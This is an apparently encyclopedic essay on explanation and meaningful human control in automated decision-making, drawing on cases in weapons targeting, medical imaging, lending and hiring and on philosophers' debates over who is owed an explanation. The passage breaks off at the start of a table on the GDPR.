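# Explanation and Meaningful Human Control in Automated Decision-Making

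## What explanation and human control mean when a machine advises or decides

Automated decision-making is the use of a computer system to make a decision, or to give a recommendation that a person relies on heavily when making one. Banks use such systems to judge loan applications, hospitals to read scans and armed forces to pick out targets. A computer cannot take the blame or answer to a court, so most people who write about the subject want a human to stay in control of decisions that can do serious harm. One popular way to secure that control is to require an explanation with the system's output. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, the philosopher Scott Robbins (2019) lists Microsoft, Google, the World Economic Forum and the European Union's AI ethics guidelines among those that have adopted some version of this requirement. The requirement leaves open who should receive the explanation,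 whether that person must be an expert or bear responsibility for the result, and what the explanation should contain.

For example, a hospital might use software to analyse brain scans. On one scan, the software flags a probable tumour and shades the part of the image that contributed most to the flag. A radiologist looks at both and decides what to write in the report. The radiologist is the evaluator, the person who judges the system's output and can accept, question or overrule it. The patient is the affected person. The developer is the company that built the software and trained it on earlier scans. The supervising body is the hospital's management, which bought the software, and the regulator that allowed it onto the market.

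Now take an army that runs software over satellite pictures, phone records and other intelligence. The software nominates a building as a military target, and an officer, here the evaluator, decides whether to strike it. The affected people are whoever is in the building or near it, and unlike the patient they will probably not hear of the decision before it takes effect. A defence contractor or the army's own programmers developed the software. Supervision falls to higher command and to the lawyers who review new weapons, often out of public view: the United Kingdom did not publish its weapon reviews, as Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out. (Article 36 is a British organisation that campaigns for legal limits on weapons.)

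A loan application is a third, simpler case. The loan officer is the evaluator, the applicant is the affected person, a software firm is the developer, and the bank's management and its regulator are the supervisors.

### In, on and off the loop

In all three cases the software is a decision support system, which recommends or ranks options and leaves the formal decision to a person. Under full automation the output takes effect by itself, as when the bank's computer sends the refusal or the weapon fires.

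Writers on weapons describe a person's role in relation to a loop, the cycle in which a system senses something, selects a response and acts. A human is in the loop if the system must wait for that person's approval before each action, and on the loop if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. A human is off the loop if nobody approves or supervises the individual action. The Turkish news outlet Anews, in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), describes this last arrangement, in which a person activates a weapon that then selects and attacks a target on its own, so the operator may not know precisely what it will hit, or when or where. The crew of a remotely operated drone, by contrast, may make all of these choices.

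Medicine has the same range. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias discusses a program that looked for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. It was meant for places without a senior pathologist, such as poor rural areas, so no expert would be there to check its diagnoses.

A machine that advises can need little change to become one that decides. Article 36 quotes a 2011 British doctrine note describing a hypothetical unmanned aircraft that would search an area for a certain type of target and report what it found to a supervisor, who would then authorise an attack. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and would be lawful if someone could show that the controlling system applied the legal tests properly.

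People in the loop can contribute very different amounts to a decision. The term covers both an officer who has thirty seconds per building and sees only an address and a score, and an officer who spends a day going through the intelligence with analysts.

### Why a trained network is opaque and a written rule is not

The officer with only an address and a score may have so little to go on because of how the software works. Suppose a bank employee writes a rule to refuse any applicant whose monthly debts exceed 40 per cent of income. Anyone who reads the rule can see why it led to a refusal, and anyone with the authority can change the threshold. Early medical programs worked like this. MYCIN, a research system of the 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis.

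Developers train a neural network, the type of model behind most software that reads images, on examples instead of writing its rules themselves. In a network that checks scans for tumours, the brightness values of the pixels pass through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number, and the last layer produces a score for "tumour". The weights start out more or less random. Developers run the network on thousands of scans that doctors have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the scores move closer to the labels. What the network has learned is spread across all the weights, perhaps millions of them, and usually no single weight stands for "irregular edge" or "swelling".

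A network therefore contains no list of what it has learned. Matthias argues that people can test it on examples but cannot look up what it has stored or, more importantly in his view, what it has failed to store. The same property makes networks useful, because they can learn distinctions that their trainers cannot state as a rule.

A model is opaque when people know its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. The developer of the tumour software can print out every weight and still not understand how it reaches its results. Secrecy is a different problem, though also a serious one, as Robbins grants. In that case an explanation exists but the owner declines to give it, as when a bank keeps a readable rule from its customers.

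Matthias's account, now more than twenty years old, needs some qualification. Researchers have since learned to pick out patterns inside some networks that correspond to recognisable concepts, and the field of explainable AI (XAI) develops methods to make a model's behaviour or a single output understandable. However, *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) points out that several of the best-known methods describe a simpler approximation of the network instead of its actual workings. An explanation can be easy to read without being faithful, that is, without matching what actually produced the output.

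### What people mean by "explanation"

Gilpin and her co-authors give the example of a self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the car's software interpreted its inputs. The passenger wants to know that the car swerved to save a life. A court wants to find the rules behind the decision to work out who has to pay for the wall. All three want an explanation, but an answer that satisfies one may be useless to the others.

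Separating four questions clears up much of the confusion: how the system works in general, what caused this particular output, which considerations counted for and against it, and whether those considerations justify it. The answers for two imaginary outputs might be as follows.

| Question | The brain scan | The building |
|---|---|---|
| How does the system work? | A network trained on labelled scans gives each new scan a score for "tumour". | A model scores buildings by their likeness to known military sites. |
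| What caused this output? | Pixels in one region of the left temporal lobe raised the score most. | Data from twelve phones raised the score most. |
| Which considerations counted? | An irregular mass with swelling around it counted for a tumour. | Visits by people who also visit an arms depot counted for military use; a clinic on the ground floor counted against. |
| Do they justify it? | Accepted practice treats such a mass as grounds for further tests. | The law asks whether the building is a military objective and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. |

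Robbins illustrates the difference between causes and considerations with an example in which his daughter has hit her brother. She could say that she raised her right arm and moved it forward at high velocity, but Robbins wants to hear that her brother took her favourite stuffed animal, because he can judge whether that is a good reason. Similarly, when Google's image software labelled two young Black people as gorillas, nobody would have been satisfied to hear that the picture correlated with training images of gorillas. An answer to the third question is a reason explanation, which states the considerations for and against an output in a form that people can assess. The shading on the brain scan falls short of this because it shows which region affected the score, but not whether the network responded to the mass, the swelling or a flaw in the image.

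The fourth question needs separate treatment because a correct decision can rest on a bad reason. Robbins imagines choosing a chess move because it makes the board look more balanced. The move might be the best one available, but nobody should take his advice on the next. Likewise, if software flags a man as a dangerous criminal because of his race, that reason is unacceptable even if he is in fact dangerous.

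In a less obvious example from medical imaging, Gilpin and colleagues note that a heat map (shading of the kind in the tumour case) may highlight the name of the hospital printed on a cancer image. If that hospital treats many cancer patients, its name will predict cancer fairly well, and the software could perform well there and fail elsewhere. The heat map accurately shows what the model relied on, and the fault is in the model. A radiologist who saw only the correct diagnoses would have no warning of this fault.

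Good reasons can also lead to a wrong answer, as when a mass with every sign of a tumour turns out to be an abscess. An explanation therefore lets the evaluator judge the reasons for a decision, but does not establish that the decision is right. The evaluator's sense of having understood is weak evidence that the reasons are good or that the decision is right. Gilpin and her co-authors cite 1978 work by the psychologist Ellen Langer, who found that people were satisfied with statements that were phrased as explanations but told them nothing.

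### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

The phrase "meaningful human control" began in the debate about autonomous weapons. Article 36 coined it, according to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Britain had promised that weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 replied in April 2013 that the promise meant little without a standard, since some human sets the parameters of even a fully autonomous weapon's mission. It asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with three minimum requirements: the operator and the planners need adequate information, a person has to start the attack by a positive action, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack have to be accountable for the outcome. The required information included why any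 specific object had been suggested as a target, so the idea included a demand for explanation from the start. Article 36 (2015) later wrote that control has to be more than a person pressing a button on a computer's instruction.

Roff and Moyes (2016) gave a fuller account of this in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats in Geneva. They wanted technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent, so that a user can, if necessary, query the system about its goals and reasoning. The user also needs accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the setting. Someone must be able to act and intervene in time, and someone must be accountable afterwards. Transparency is only one of these requirements, so even a clear explanation would not be enough if it arrived after the strike. Roff and Moyes also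 insisted that people must control each attack, because a general who issues a broad order does not control the separate attacks that a machine carries out under it.

People have used the phrase "meaningful human control" to mean different things. UNIDIR found that some wanted an operator to make every critical decision, while others thought that good design and reliable behaviour could amount to control without anyone approving each attack. It also noted that speakers often didn't specify whether they meant control over the weapon, some of its functions, or the individual attack.

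States still disagree about human control of autonomous weapons. In September 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular arms, agreed on a non-binding text about these weapons after the United States had sought flexibility on human judgment, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* (2026). Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a binding treaty, reports in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, but that the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In November a review conference gave experts two years to develop an instrument but left open whether it would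 be legally binding, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

By 2019, Robbins observes, the phrase "meaningful human control" had spread to civilian uses, and writers were treating it as an ideal for any AI that works in morally sensitive settings. He takes the demand for explanation to imply a particular kind of control, in which a person who knows why a system produced an output can "accept, disregard, challenge, or overrule" it. He does not claim that this is the best conception of control. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, for example, ask instead whether a system's behaviour tracks human values and whether responsibility for it traces back to a person.

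### The responsibility gap

Control matters partly because blame depends on it. In the account that Matthias adopts, a person can fairly be held responsible for an outcome only if that person knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among suitable alternatives. This condition causes little trouble with ordinary machines. The manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who follows it gains control and accepts responsibility. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible for the defect.

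A machine that keeps learning after it is sold does not fit this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable cost. The user gave no wrong command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would do after months of adjustment. This is a responsibility gap, a case in which harm occurs and nobody can fairly be held responsible. The cancer program raises the same problem with higher stakes. Its designers accepted more false alarms in order to make missed cancers very unlikely. Matthias thinks this was the right choice, but a healthy patient who is diagnosed with cancer may still find nobody to blame.

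Roff and Moyes are less pessimistic about weapons. They argue that many of the puzzles arise because people start to treat the weapon as an agent when it is a tool. If the law requires a person to control each attack, that person answers for it. This works only if the person has real control. An officer who approves a building without knowing why the software nominated it may formally satisfy the rule but still fail Matthias's condition about knowing the facts. A good explanation could fix that, but it could not give the officer the time to think or the authority to refuse, which are just as necessary for a free choice.

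The literature contains four answers to the question of who should receive an explanation. Some argue that it should go to the evaluator, such as the radiologist or the officer, who has to accept or overrule the output. Others argue that the developer or the bank, hospital or army owes it to the affected person, who has to live with the decision and may want to contest it. Sceptics answer that often nobody needs an explanation of the single output if someone has thoroughly tested the system for that use. A fourth group argues that people across the whole organisation need explanations, from designers and operators to managers and outside inspectors, because no one person at a screen can exercise control alone.

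## The view that explanations belong to the person who decides

One reason to want an explanation is to find out what went wrong after an accident, for instance when a self-driving car has swerved into a barrier and killed its passenger. Robbins considers this purpose too narrow. Everyone notices a crash, but an applicant whom a bank wrongly refuses a loan may never learn that anything went wrong, so nobody would think to ask. Someone therefore has to check the grounds for the refusal when the bank makes it, to make sure that it does not rest on something irrelevant or unethical, such as skin colour. His argument about who this should be runs as follows:

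1. People require explanations so that a human can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule an output.
2. To do this for good reasons, the human has to judge whether the considerations behind the output fit the norms and best practice of the field.
3. Only someone with knowledge of the field can judge that.
4. The person who uses the system has this knowledge and answers for the decision.
5. The explanation should therefore go to the user, even if the decision is about someone else.

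In the tumour case, a patient will probably learn nothing from the heat map, and neither will anyone else without very specific medical training. Patients trust their physician to make a justified decision in line with current practice, as they do with any other diagnosis. The physician is ultimately responsible for that decision and so needs to be able to evaluate the explanation.

The loan case works the same way. Suppose the software refuses an application and lists a high debt-to-income ratio among its considerations. Someone who knows lending can tell whether the ratio is high enough to justify a refusal. The applicant may find the information interesting but probably can't judge that, and each further consideration on the list makes it harder.

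Robbins grants that affected people should sometimes get an explanation too, so that they can contest a decision or find out what to change. He claims only that giving them one does not bring the output under human control. Whether he is right depends on what control means. An applicant cannot overrule the bank's software, but can challenge its output, and often has a stronger motive to do so than the loan officer.

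The argument also uses both knowledge and responsibility to identify who should receive an explanation, but different people may have them. The radiologist has both, whereas in a bank, a risk analyst at head office may know which ratios are acceptable but never see the application, and the loan officer who signs the refusal may know little about credit risk.

### Herbert and April

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also conclude that explanations belong to the person who decides. Like Matthias, they start from the knowledge condition on responsibility. In their version, a person is directly responsible for an action only if she is in a position to know it under the relevant description. Suppose a woman flips a switch to turn on the light and, through a combination of circumstances she could not have foreseen,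 electrocutes her neighbour. Both descriptions fit the same action, but she is responsible only for turning on the light.

Their main example is Herbert, a human resources manager who has to fill a management post. April, a Black woman, has applied. The company's software ranks the applicants and recommends excluding her, and Herbert follows the recommendation. The software is biased against Black women, but it has official accreditation, so Herbert has good reason to think it is fair. He knows that he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her, so it would be unfair to blame him for discrimination.

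An explanation would change this. If it showed that April's race and gender had lowered her rank, Herbert would know that following the recommendation was discriminatory. More realistically, it might list her university, her hobbies and her postcode. Herbert might then recognise a historically Black university and a mostly Black neighbourhood, and check how the software ranks similar candidates from elsewhere. He would then know that the ranking was probably discriminatory, and it would be fair to blame him if he followed it anyway.

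Baum and colleagues think that blaming the developer, or whoever bought the software, often fails. Many people contribute to such a system, and perhaps none of them could have foreseen this output. Even the least biased system that anyone could build may err in rare cases, and then its makers have done nothing wrong. But Baum and colleagues still want somebody to be responsible, because people who can expect blame take more care. And unlike the victim of a natural disaster, April was harmed by a system that people set up and used, so she should be able to demand an apology from someone.

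In a second version of the story, Herbert has read the ten best applications himself and put April in his top three. She has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and a period of work abroad. These are good reasons but not conclusive ones. The software's top three does not include her. The software may have a bug or a bias, or it may have detected a pattern that Herbert missed, that applicants with exactly this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so either choice would be arbitrary. Even if he wanted to damage the company by hiring badly, he would not know whether to keep April in or leave her out.

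Baum and colleagues turn this into a dilemma. When Herbert and the software agree, its recommendation is pointless, since he would have made the same choice without it. If they disagree and his own reasons are inconclusive, he cannot make a well-founded choice, which undermines the responsibility he was there to bear. An explanation removes the problem because it lets him compare his reasons with those behind the recommendation.

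The first half of this dilemma is too strong. A second radiologist who reads a scan independently and agrees with the first gives her good grounds for more confidence, even without stating any reasons. The second half has an exception, which the authors concede in a footnote, because a track record can settle some disagreements. If the software had been right in 95 of the last 100 disputed cases, deferring to it would not be arbitrary. They answer that the person and the software may have equally good records, and that a record is hard to establish at all for a task like hiring. This is plausible for hiring, since a company never finds out how the people it rejected would have done, but less so for tumours, where a biopsy can often settle the matter. The argument from disagreement is therefore strongest for decisions whose results nobody can check.

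The authors allow other exceptions. They think it might be acceptable for nobody to be directly responsible for a particular crash if self-driving cars proved clearly safer than human drivers and a critical situation left no time for an explanation. They refuse to extend this to lethal autonomous weapons because they think the stakes are too high, though they acknowledge that the operator may have no time for an explanation there either.

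Others deny that responsibility depends on explanation in this way. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby accept that opaque medical AI creates responsibility gaps, but propose that the people involved voluntarily take some responsibility for outcomes that are not strictly their fault. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that using AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. If either is right, the need to hold someone responsible is a weaker reason for demanding explanations. But Herbert's practical difficulty remains, because even if a hospital promised to answer for every mistake, a radiologist who disagreed with the software would still have no grounds for siding with it or against it. Brand, a doctoral researcher at Télécom Paris, makes his own case for explanation on these practical grounds. He argues that an explanation helps preserve meaningful human control because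 it allows people to justify what they do, and being able to justify it is what makes them responsible.

### What Herbert needs to know

Baum and colleagues favour reason explanations because people already use reasons to settle disagreements with each other. A good explanation would identify the most important information that counted for or against April, how heavily each piece counted, and whether any fact changed the weight of another.

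They illustrate the last requirement with a case in which April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university. Because of the bribe, the software no longer counts the Yale degree in April's favour, and it also counts the bribe against her integrity. Herbert, who in this variant has a low moral character, agrees that the degree no longer counts but thinks the bribe itself counts in her favour, because it shows that she comes from a rich and well-connected family. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in the input for the output to change. Here it would tell Herbert that the software would have recommended April without the bribe. This is true, but Herbert cannot tell from it whether the bribe cancelled the degree, counted against April or did both, so he doesn't know which part of the software's assessment he disputes.

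Existing methods do not capture this kind of detail well. One of the best known is LIME, which Baum and colleagues suggest as a starting point. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* describes LIME as building a simple linear equation that approximates the opaque model's behaviour in a limited set of circumstances. Roughly, LIME varies the input, records how the output changes and fits the equation to the results. A linear equation adds up separate contributions, so it cannot represent one fact cancelling another.

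For example, suppose the software gives an applicant 2 points for a Yale degree, or none if a bribe secured their place, and subtracts 3 points for a bribe.

| Version of the application | Software's score |
|---|---|
| Yale degree and bribe (April's own) | −3 |
| Yale degree, no bribe | 2 |
| Bribe, no Yale degree | −3 |
| Neither | 0 |

The linear equation that best fits these four scores gives 1 point for the degree and −4 for the bribe. Herbert would conclude that April's degree had counted slightly in her favour, when it had made no difference. LIME gives more weight to versions that resemble the original application, which reduces this error but does not remove it.

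*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) makes a more basic objection. A reason explanation requires a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, and someone who can accurately state why that decision-maker took something to count in favour of the decision. Opaque models and the methods for explaining them do not meet these conditions. The paper recommends treating the output of such methods as causal explanations, and warns that talk of reasons may create false expectations and lead users to over-rely on the system.

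Baum and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by using "reason" in a thin sense, for any information that plays the right role in producing the output, whether or not the system is aware of anything. This thin sense is enough for some purposes. If Herbert learns that applicants with April's combination of strengths tend to leave early, he can ask whether this is true and whether it matters for the post, even if the software doesn't care about staff turnover. But he has to do this weighing himself, and the warning applies if he mistakes the explanation for the considered opinion of a colleague who has already done it.

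### Who has the knowledge to judge an explanation

Robbins assumes that the user of a system knows the field, but the intended users of Matthias's cancer program had no expert on hand who could have judged a heat map. Robbins's argument therefore implies that nobody on site could have used the explanation.

Herbert has to recognise a historically Black university, and know that a model can discriminate through innocent-looking details, to see the problem with April's ranking. Even a manager who is good at hiring may lack this knowledge. Baum and colleagues accept that in that case Herbert may not be responsible for the discrimination, and suggest that the blame may pass to someone who failed to make sure he was competent for his role.

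Training in machine learning does not close this gap by itself. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, cites an experiment by Moreira Cunha and Diniz Junqueira Barbosa in which people with advanced knowledge of mathematics and machine learning classified cases. One group received explanations from SHAP, a popular method that scores each input's importance to the output. The explanations confused this group, and it did no better than the group without explanations.

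The affected person also knows things that the expert does not. Baum and colleagues distinguish disagreements of fact, in which a person and a system represent the world differently, from disagreements of relation, in which they differ over what the facts support. A loan officer is well placed to judge a relation, such as whether a debt-to-income ratio of 45 per cent justifies a refusal. The applicant may know that the figure is wrong because it includes a car loan she has already repaid. An officer who checked only whether the reason fitted lending practice would accept the reason and confirm a mistaken refusal.

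In the targeting case, the officer cannot ask the affected people. People inside the building may know that the visitors who also go to the arms depot come only for the clinic, while the officer may know only that such visits often indicate military use.

Someone has to judge whether the considerations support the output, so Robbins's argument is a good reason to give the evaluator an explanation, but not to give it to the evaluator alone when other people are better placed to check the facts.

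### When the explanation does not match the model

An evaluator can judge only the considerations that the explanation presents. If the software lowered April's rank because of her postcode and the explanation mentions only her work experience, Herbert is no better informed than before. He may even be worse off, because others will think he knew what he was doing.

Robbins now regards this as a fundamental problem. In his 2025 paper, he compares an explanation to a translation. Someone who knows no German cannot judge whether "have a nice day" is a good translation of a German sentence. Similarly, he argues, nobody can read the patterns inside an opaque model, so nobody can judge how well an explanation puts them into human terms. If so, LIME and SHAP just add one opaque process to another. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) report a related criticism that such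 methods merely produce rationalisations after the fact.

The comparison goes too far, because an analyst can test an explanation without reading the model. If an explanation attributes a building's score to data from twelve phones, the analyst can remove those data and run the software again. If the score hardly changes, the explanation was wrong, or at least incomplete. Baum and colleagues rely on the same idea when they require a simpler model used for explanation to give roughly the same recommendations as the original for similar inputs. But two models can agree on every case that someone tries and still work differently inside. An officer with thirty seconds per building also cannot run any tests, so someone else would have to run them in advance.

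Peters offers a more general defence in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024). Writing about AI in science, he argues that explanation methods can provide reasons to support an opaque system's outputs, which others can then examine. People may remain unsure what caused an output, but he thinks some uncertainty about conclusions is unavoidable even in research done entirely by humans, because any inference from observed cases can turn out wrong. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands certainty, but it does not establish that a particular explanation is accurate enough for a hiring decision or an air strike.

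### Decisions and systems

Robbins thinks that the usual demand for explainable AI is misplaced, because the need for an explanation belongs to a decision and not to the person or system that makes it. He expects his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but does not mind if she suddenly starts to dance and cannot say why. It would be odd to conclude that children themselves must be explicable. Some of what they do calls for an explanation because it causes harm, and Robbins thinks the same is true of software.

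Robbins gives the example of a bank that uses machine learning to detect credit card fraud. When the software flags a payment, the bank locks the card until the customer confirms that the payment was genuine. A false alarm is a nuisance, but the customer makes the final decision, and Robbins sees no reason to ask for an explanation.

He takes the same view of software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. According to the figures he cites, it recognised arrests an average of 30 seconds faster than human operators and was 93 per cent accurate, compared with 73 per cent for the operators. He argues that, at worst, the software misses an arrest and the caller is no worse off than without it.

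This last step depends on how people use the software. In a footnote, Robbins credits the philosopher Seumas Miller with the concern that operators may come to assume there is no heart attack unless the software flags one. They could then miss one they would otherwise have recognised. Whether a decision needs an explanation can therefore change after a system goes into service, even if its code stays the same.

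Robbins's principle has an advantage over rules that apply to AI in general, because a bank could not escape it by changing its technology. A loan refusal calls for an explanation whether a neural network, a written rule or an employee produced it. Determining which decisions require an explanation is difficult. Robbins concludes that nobody should use machine learning to make the ones that do, which few supporters of explainable AI would accept.

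### The catch-22

Robbins names his argument for this conclusion after Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*. An airman in the novel can get out of combat duty only if he is insane and asks to be excused, but asking proves that he is sane. Robbins argues that explainable AI has a similar problem. An explanation helps the evaluator only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable. But if she knows that, a programmer can write those considerations into an ordinary rule-based program, which anyone can read, and there is no need for machine learning.

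In his example, the software accepts one loan application because the applicant has little debt relative to savings and a high income relative to rent. It refuses another because the applicant is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. The loan officer can approve the first explanation and reject the second. But then the bank could have written a program that uses debt, savings, income and rent and leaves out height and neighbourhood.

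The weak point is the step from judging considerations to writing them down. The officer can reject the second explanation just by knowing that height and skin colour are not good reasons for a loan, without having a list of the reasons that are. Recognising a bad reason is generally much easier than listing all the good ones and saying how much each should count.

However, an evaluator who knows only which considerations are forbidden can reject some outputs but has no basis for endorsing the rest. Robbins imagines a diagnostic program that relies on a very specific eye colour. A doctor could not immediately say whether this was a good reason, and someone would have to test whether the colour is associated with the disease.

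A bank may also know every acceptable consideration but not how much weight to give each one. It has to learn from data on past loans how much extra income makes up for a given debt, and whether the debt matters less for someone with a secure job. Robbins could reply that the bank can find these weights with a simple statistical formula that people can read, without an opaque network. He may well be right about loans. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between a model's accuracy and how easy it is to explain, though such a trade-off is often assumed.

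The pattern that Herbert missed is harder for Robbins to accommodate. It works as an answer to the catch-22, though Baum and colleagues do not present it as one. Herbert's list of acceptable considerations included each of April's strengths, but not the fact that the combination predicts an early departure. He can still judge that pattern once he hears of it. In the eye-colour case, Robbins answers that people can test such a discovery and then add it to the written rules. But machine learning would still have had to make the discovery first, so it was not redundant, and a company that kept discovering patterns in this way would have a continuing use for it.

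Images create the most serious difficulty. Radiologists know that an irregular mass with swelling around it can indicate a tumour, but that knowledge is not enough to write a rule that finds such a mass among millions of brightness values. Robbins himself wrote in 2019 that doctors struggle to describe what a malignant mole looks like. In 2025 he made the point more generally, writing that researchers turned to machine learning to read handwritten numbers because people could not state the patterns that distinguish one number from another.

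If that is right, people can know which considerations are acceptable and still be unable to hard-code them, so the catch-22 fails for images. The same observation supports his newer argument, since patterns that nobody can articulate are hard to explain faithfully. He still thinks explanations can help researchers, for example by suggesting an unexpected sign of skin cancer for them to test. But he now denies that they can solve an ethical problem with opaque systems because, he argues, nobody can tell whether the explanations are accurate.

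Buijsman agrees with Robbins that people must be able to explain the decision, but denies that this rules out opaque software. That requirement rules out arrangements in which the software in effect decides and a human merely checks its outputs. Opaque software may still support a person who can explain the final decision without referring to the software. For example, software could mark a region of a brain scan without giving a reason. The radiologist would examine the region and describe the mass and swelling she sees there, and a colleague could check her description against the scan.

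This solution requires that the evaluator can examine the evidence herself. An officer could use target software in the same way if analysts could confirm from the original intelligence that a building had a military use. If the software's score is the only evidence of that use, the officer cannot explain the strike without citing the score.

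## The view that explanations are owed to the person affected

One reason to think that an explanation is owed to the person affected is that she may be able to correct a mistake. The loan applicant whose debt figure included a car loan she had already repaid could have corrected it with one phone call if the bank had told her that her debts were the problem. Another reason is that she has to live with the refusal, and may want to contest it or plan around it even if the bank's facts were correct.

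Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, propose three aims for explanations designed from the perspective of the person affected. An explanation should help that person understand why the decision was reached, give them grounds to contest it, and tell them what they could change to get a better result from the current model. They argue that a counterfactual explanation can meet these aims without describing the model's internal logic. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her annual income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her one if her income had been £45,000. They want organisations to give such explanations for every automated decision, favourable or not, even if a human had some part in it.

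The income example serves the third aim best. An applicant who expects a promotion learns when to apply again, as long as the bank keeps the same model. The example can also serve the second aim, because an applicant who actually earns £46,000 will see that the bank has the wrong figure.

But a counterfactual can be true without revealing the mistake. Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose monthly debts exceed 40 per cent of monthly income. The applicant earns £2,500 a month, and the bank's file lists debts of £1,125, or 45 per cent. That includes £200 for the car loan she has repaid. Her real debts are £925, or 37 per cent, so she qualifies. The bank could truthfully tell her that it would have accepted her on an income of £2,812.50. She would conclude that she has to earn £312.50 more, when she only has to get the car loan entry deleted. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving several different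 counterfactuals, which makes it more likely that one of them mentions debts. Giving her a copy of the file would be a more reliable way to help her find the error.

Medicine has similar cases. A patient may know that the dark patch on her brain scan is the site of an operation she had abroad, which is not in her hospital file. The radiologist can judge what such a patch usually indicates, but only the patient can tell the radiologist about the operation.

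### Vredenburgh's argument for a right

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model to evaluate its schoolteachers and used the results to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses this case to argue that people affected by such decisions have a moral right to an explanation, whether or not the law grants one.

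She follows T. M. Scanlon in treating a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. To justify such a limit, she has to show that it protects an important and widespread interest against a real threat, that it does so better than the alternatives, and that nobody could reasonably reject the burden it imposes. She calls this interest "informed self-advocacy", the ability to influence the rules you live under, to work out what you must do to meet them, and to get mistakes and unfair decisions corrected. These abilities support each other. For example, it makes little sense to spend years qualifying for a post if a clerical error could lose you the job and nobody would fix it.

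The right applies to institutions that have power over people who cannot reasonably avoid them. These include welfare offices and private firms that distribute goods people need for a decent life. The right doesn't depend on computers, since an ordinary bureaucracy can be just as opaque. Vredenburgh agrees with Robbins that the demand for explanation does not come from the technology, but she directs the explanation to a different person.

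Some evidence that a decision was unfair may not be enough for a person to contest it, although a sceptic could reply that people need nothing more. Vredenburgh considers the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. Each application included a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, used this evidence to file a discrimination complaint, but most people in Behm's position do not have a parent with legal training. Someone who learns only that she was rejected for a job because of her credit score probably won't know that the employer took the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one. To contest the decision, she needs to know why the employer thought the score mattered.

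Vredenburgh proposes that institutions explain the general rule behind a decision and the main reasons for it. For people who want to plan ahead, she would add findings about what generally causes the outcome the institution cares about, such as repaying a loan. These findings differ from a counterfactual about the model, such as telling an applicant that two fewer credit cards would have changed the result. The applicant could cancel two cards without becoming any more likely to repay.

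The hardest part of her argument is showing that institutions can give useful explanations at a reasonable cost. A short explanation may leave out what matters, most people cannot use a long one, and tailoring one to each person would be very expensive. She answers that institutions can describe the rules in general terms and pay for experts who help people use them free of charge. Caseworkers used to give this kind of help in Indiana's welfare system. After the state automated eligibility decisions in a pilot programme, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call to find out which form or signature was missing.

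Knowing the general rule behind a decision is sometimes enough to correct it. The Australian government used an algorithm to look for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's annual income evenly across the year. Many claimants had seasonal work, so the algorithm assigned them income in periods when they had earned little or nothing, and the government sent them mistaken debt notices. Once the method became public, people could correct the mistakes without an individual explanation.

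That worked because the rule was simple and wrong for a whole class of people. It would not have helped the applicant with the car loan, since nothing was wrong with the bank's rule. For an opaque model, Vredenburgh also relies on a simpler model that approximates it, which raises the problem of faithfulness again. She accepts that some processes may allow only abstract and somewhat inaccurate explanations, and she would tolerate this for benefits. But when an institution imposes serious harms or decides on entitlements, she would forbid opaque procedures that leave people unable to understand how to follow the rules.

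*No right to an explanation*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, denies that such a right exists in most cases, including a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained. Vredenburgh's argument seems easiest to challenge where she claims that explanations are necessary. If independent auditors could find every unfair rule and every wrong entry, applicants would lose much less by not getting an explanation. Auditors are well placed to find unfair rules, but they cannot know that an applicant has repaid her car loan.

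Existing law gives some support to her claim about cost. American lenders must already tell applicants the principal reasons for a refusal, and saying that the applicant's credit score was too low is not enough.

### What the GDPR gives the affected person

The main European law on the subject is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It places duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides how and why to use someone's personal data.

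| Provision | What it contains |
|---|---|
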